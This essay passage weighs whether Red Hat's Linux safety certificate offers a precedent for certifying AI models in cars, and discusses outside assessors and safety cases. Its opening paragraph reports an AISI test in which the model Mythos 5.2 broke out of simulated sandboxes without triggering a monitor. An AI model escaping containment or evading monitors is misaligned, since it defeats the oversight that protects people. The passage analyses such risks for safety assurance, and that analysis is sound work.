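Arguments about Linux also go out of date, because each new version can bring new faults. But a stronger AI model may get around restrictions that held its predecessor, whereas a better scheduler does not help the kernel get around its watchdog. AISI asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which limit what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The version tested had its safeguards switched off, and the figure excludes refusals, which made up 64% of all its runs.

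For a carmaker, this weakens the isolation argument, which carried over best from the Linux case. Isolation in the Linux designs has to stop stray writes, which are accidental. With a capable model that can issue commands, it may also have to withstand a search for gaps, which is closer to a security problem. A safety case could state this limit, for example by covering only models that have failed to break out of this sandbox in a set number of attempts. The test would then have to be repeated for every new model.

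### Outside assessors

Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, though it made no redactions.

METR got much deeper access for its study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could publish its main conclusions freely and listed what it had to leave out.

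Carmakers have already met partial disclosure with Red Hat's certificate. exida assessed Red Hat's evidence against requirements from published standards, but METR has no settled standard of that kind for catastrophic risk. More therefore depends on METR's own judgement, and readers who cannot see the evidence have less to check that judgement against.

Qualified assessors are also scarce. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) cites product testing laboratories, which grew once enough customers wanted them, as a reason for some hope. It recommends that auditors examine a company's safety culture and any safety cases along with the raw test results.

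### Safety cases for frontier AI

Since 2024, researchers have proposed safety cases for the most capable models, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included the idea in their safety frameworks. The early proposals by Clymer and colleagues and by Buhl and colleagues supported the idea by citing the method's record in industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (*Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026) think the AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In other industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. The AI versions mostly consist of an argument, made once the model is finished, that tests have not found dangerous capabilities. The three write that an aircraft engine is safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and that crash-free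 tests are only part of the evidence. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision the company has already made.

Red Hat's safety case for Linux also started from a finished kernel, which partly answers this criticism. Making a safety case after the system is built therefore doesn't invalidate it, but the case still needs safety requirements for the new use. Feakins, Habli and Morgan count these requirements among the hardest things to establish for advanced AI.

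They also suggest that the levels AI developers use, such as Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, could play a similar role to integrity levels. But an AI Safety Level is based on what a model can do, whereas an integrity level is based on a hazard in the vehicle. The AI Safety Level determines how strongly the developer must protect the model. A higher level means that the model has more dangerous abilities, and is not evidence that the model is fit for a car.

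### Whether the precedent encourages or misleads

The optimistic view is that Linux once looked as unsuitable as general-purpose AI models do now, and Red Hat still obtained a certificate without anyone having to understand every line of the kernel. *Taming Silent Failures* similarly presents its monitor as a clear path to certifying AI, even for the most critical uses.

The opposing view is that the certificate depended on properties that models lack. Engineers could read the kernel, remove parts of it, trace its faults and keep one base version for years while they gathered evidence. They also had some description of what it should do. On this view, a carmaker cannot cite Linux to show that "large and opaque" components can be certified, because Linux is not opaque.

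The first view is stronger where the design keeps safety from depending on the model, and the second where the evidence has to be about the model itself. A carmaker could reasonably offer the brake-light assistant with a fixed instruction on the screen and the model's explanation beside it, provided that the explanation cannot lead the driver to keep going. That condition is itself a safety requirement on the model's output. The simplest way to meet it is to prevent the model from commenting on red warnings until the car has stopped.
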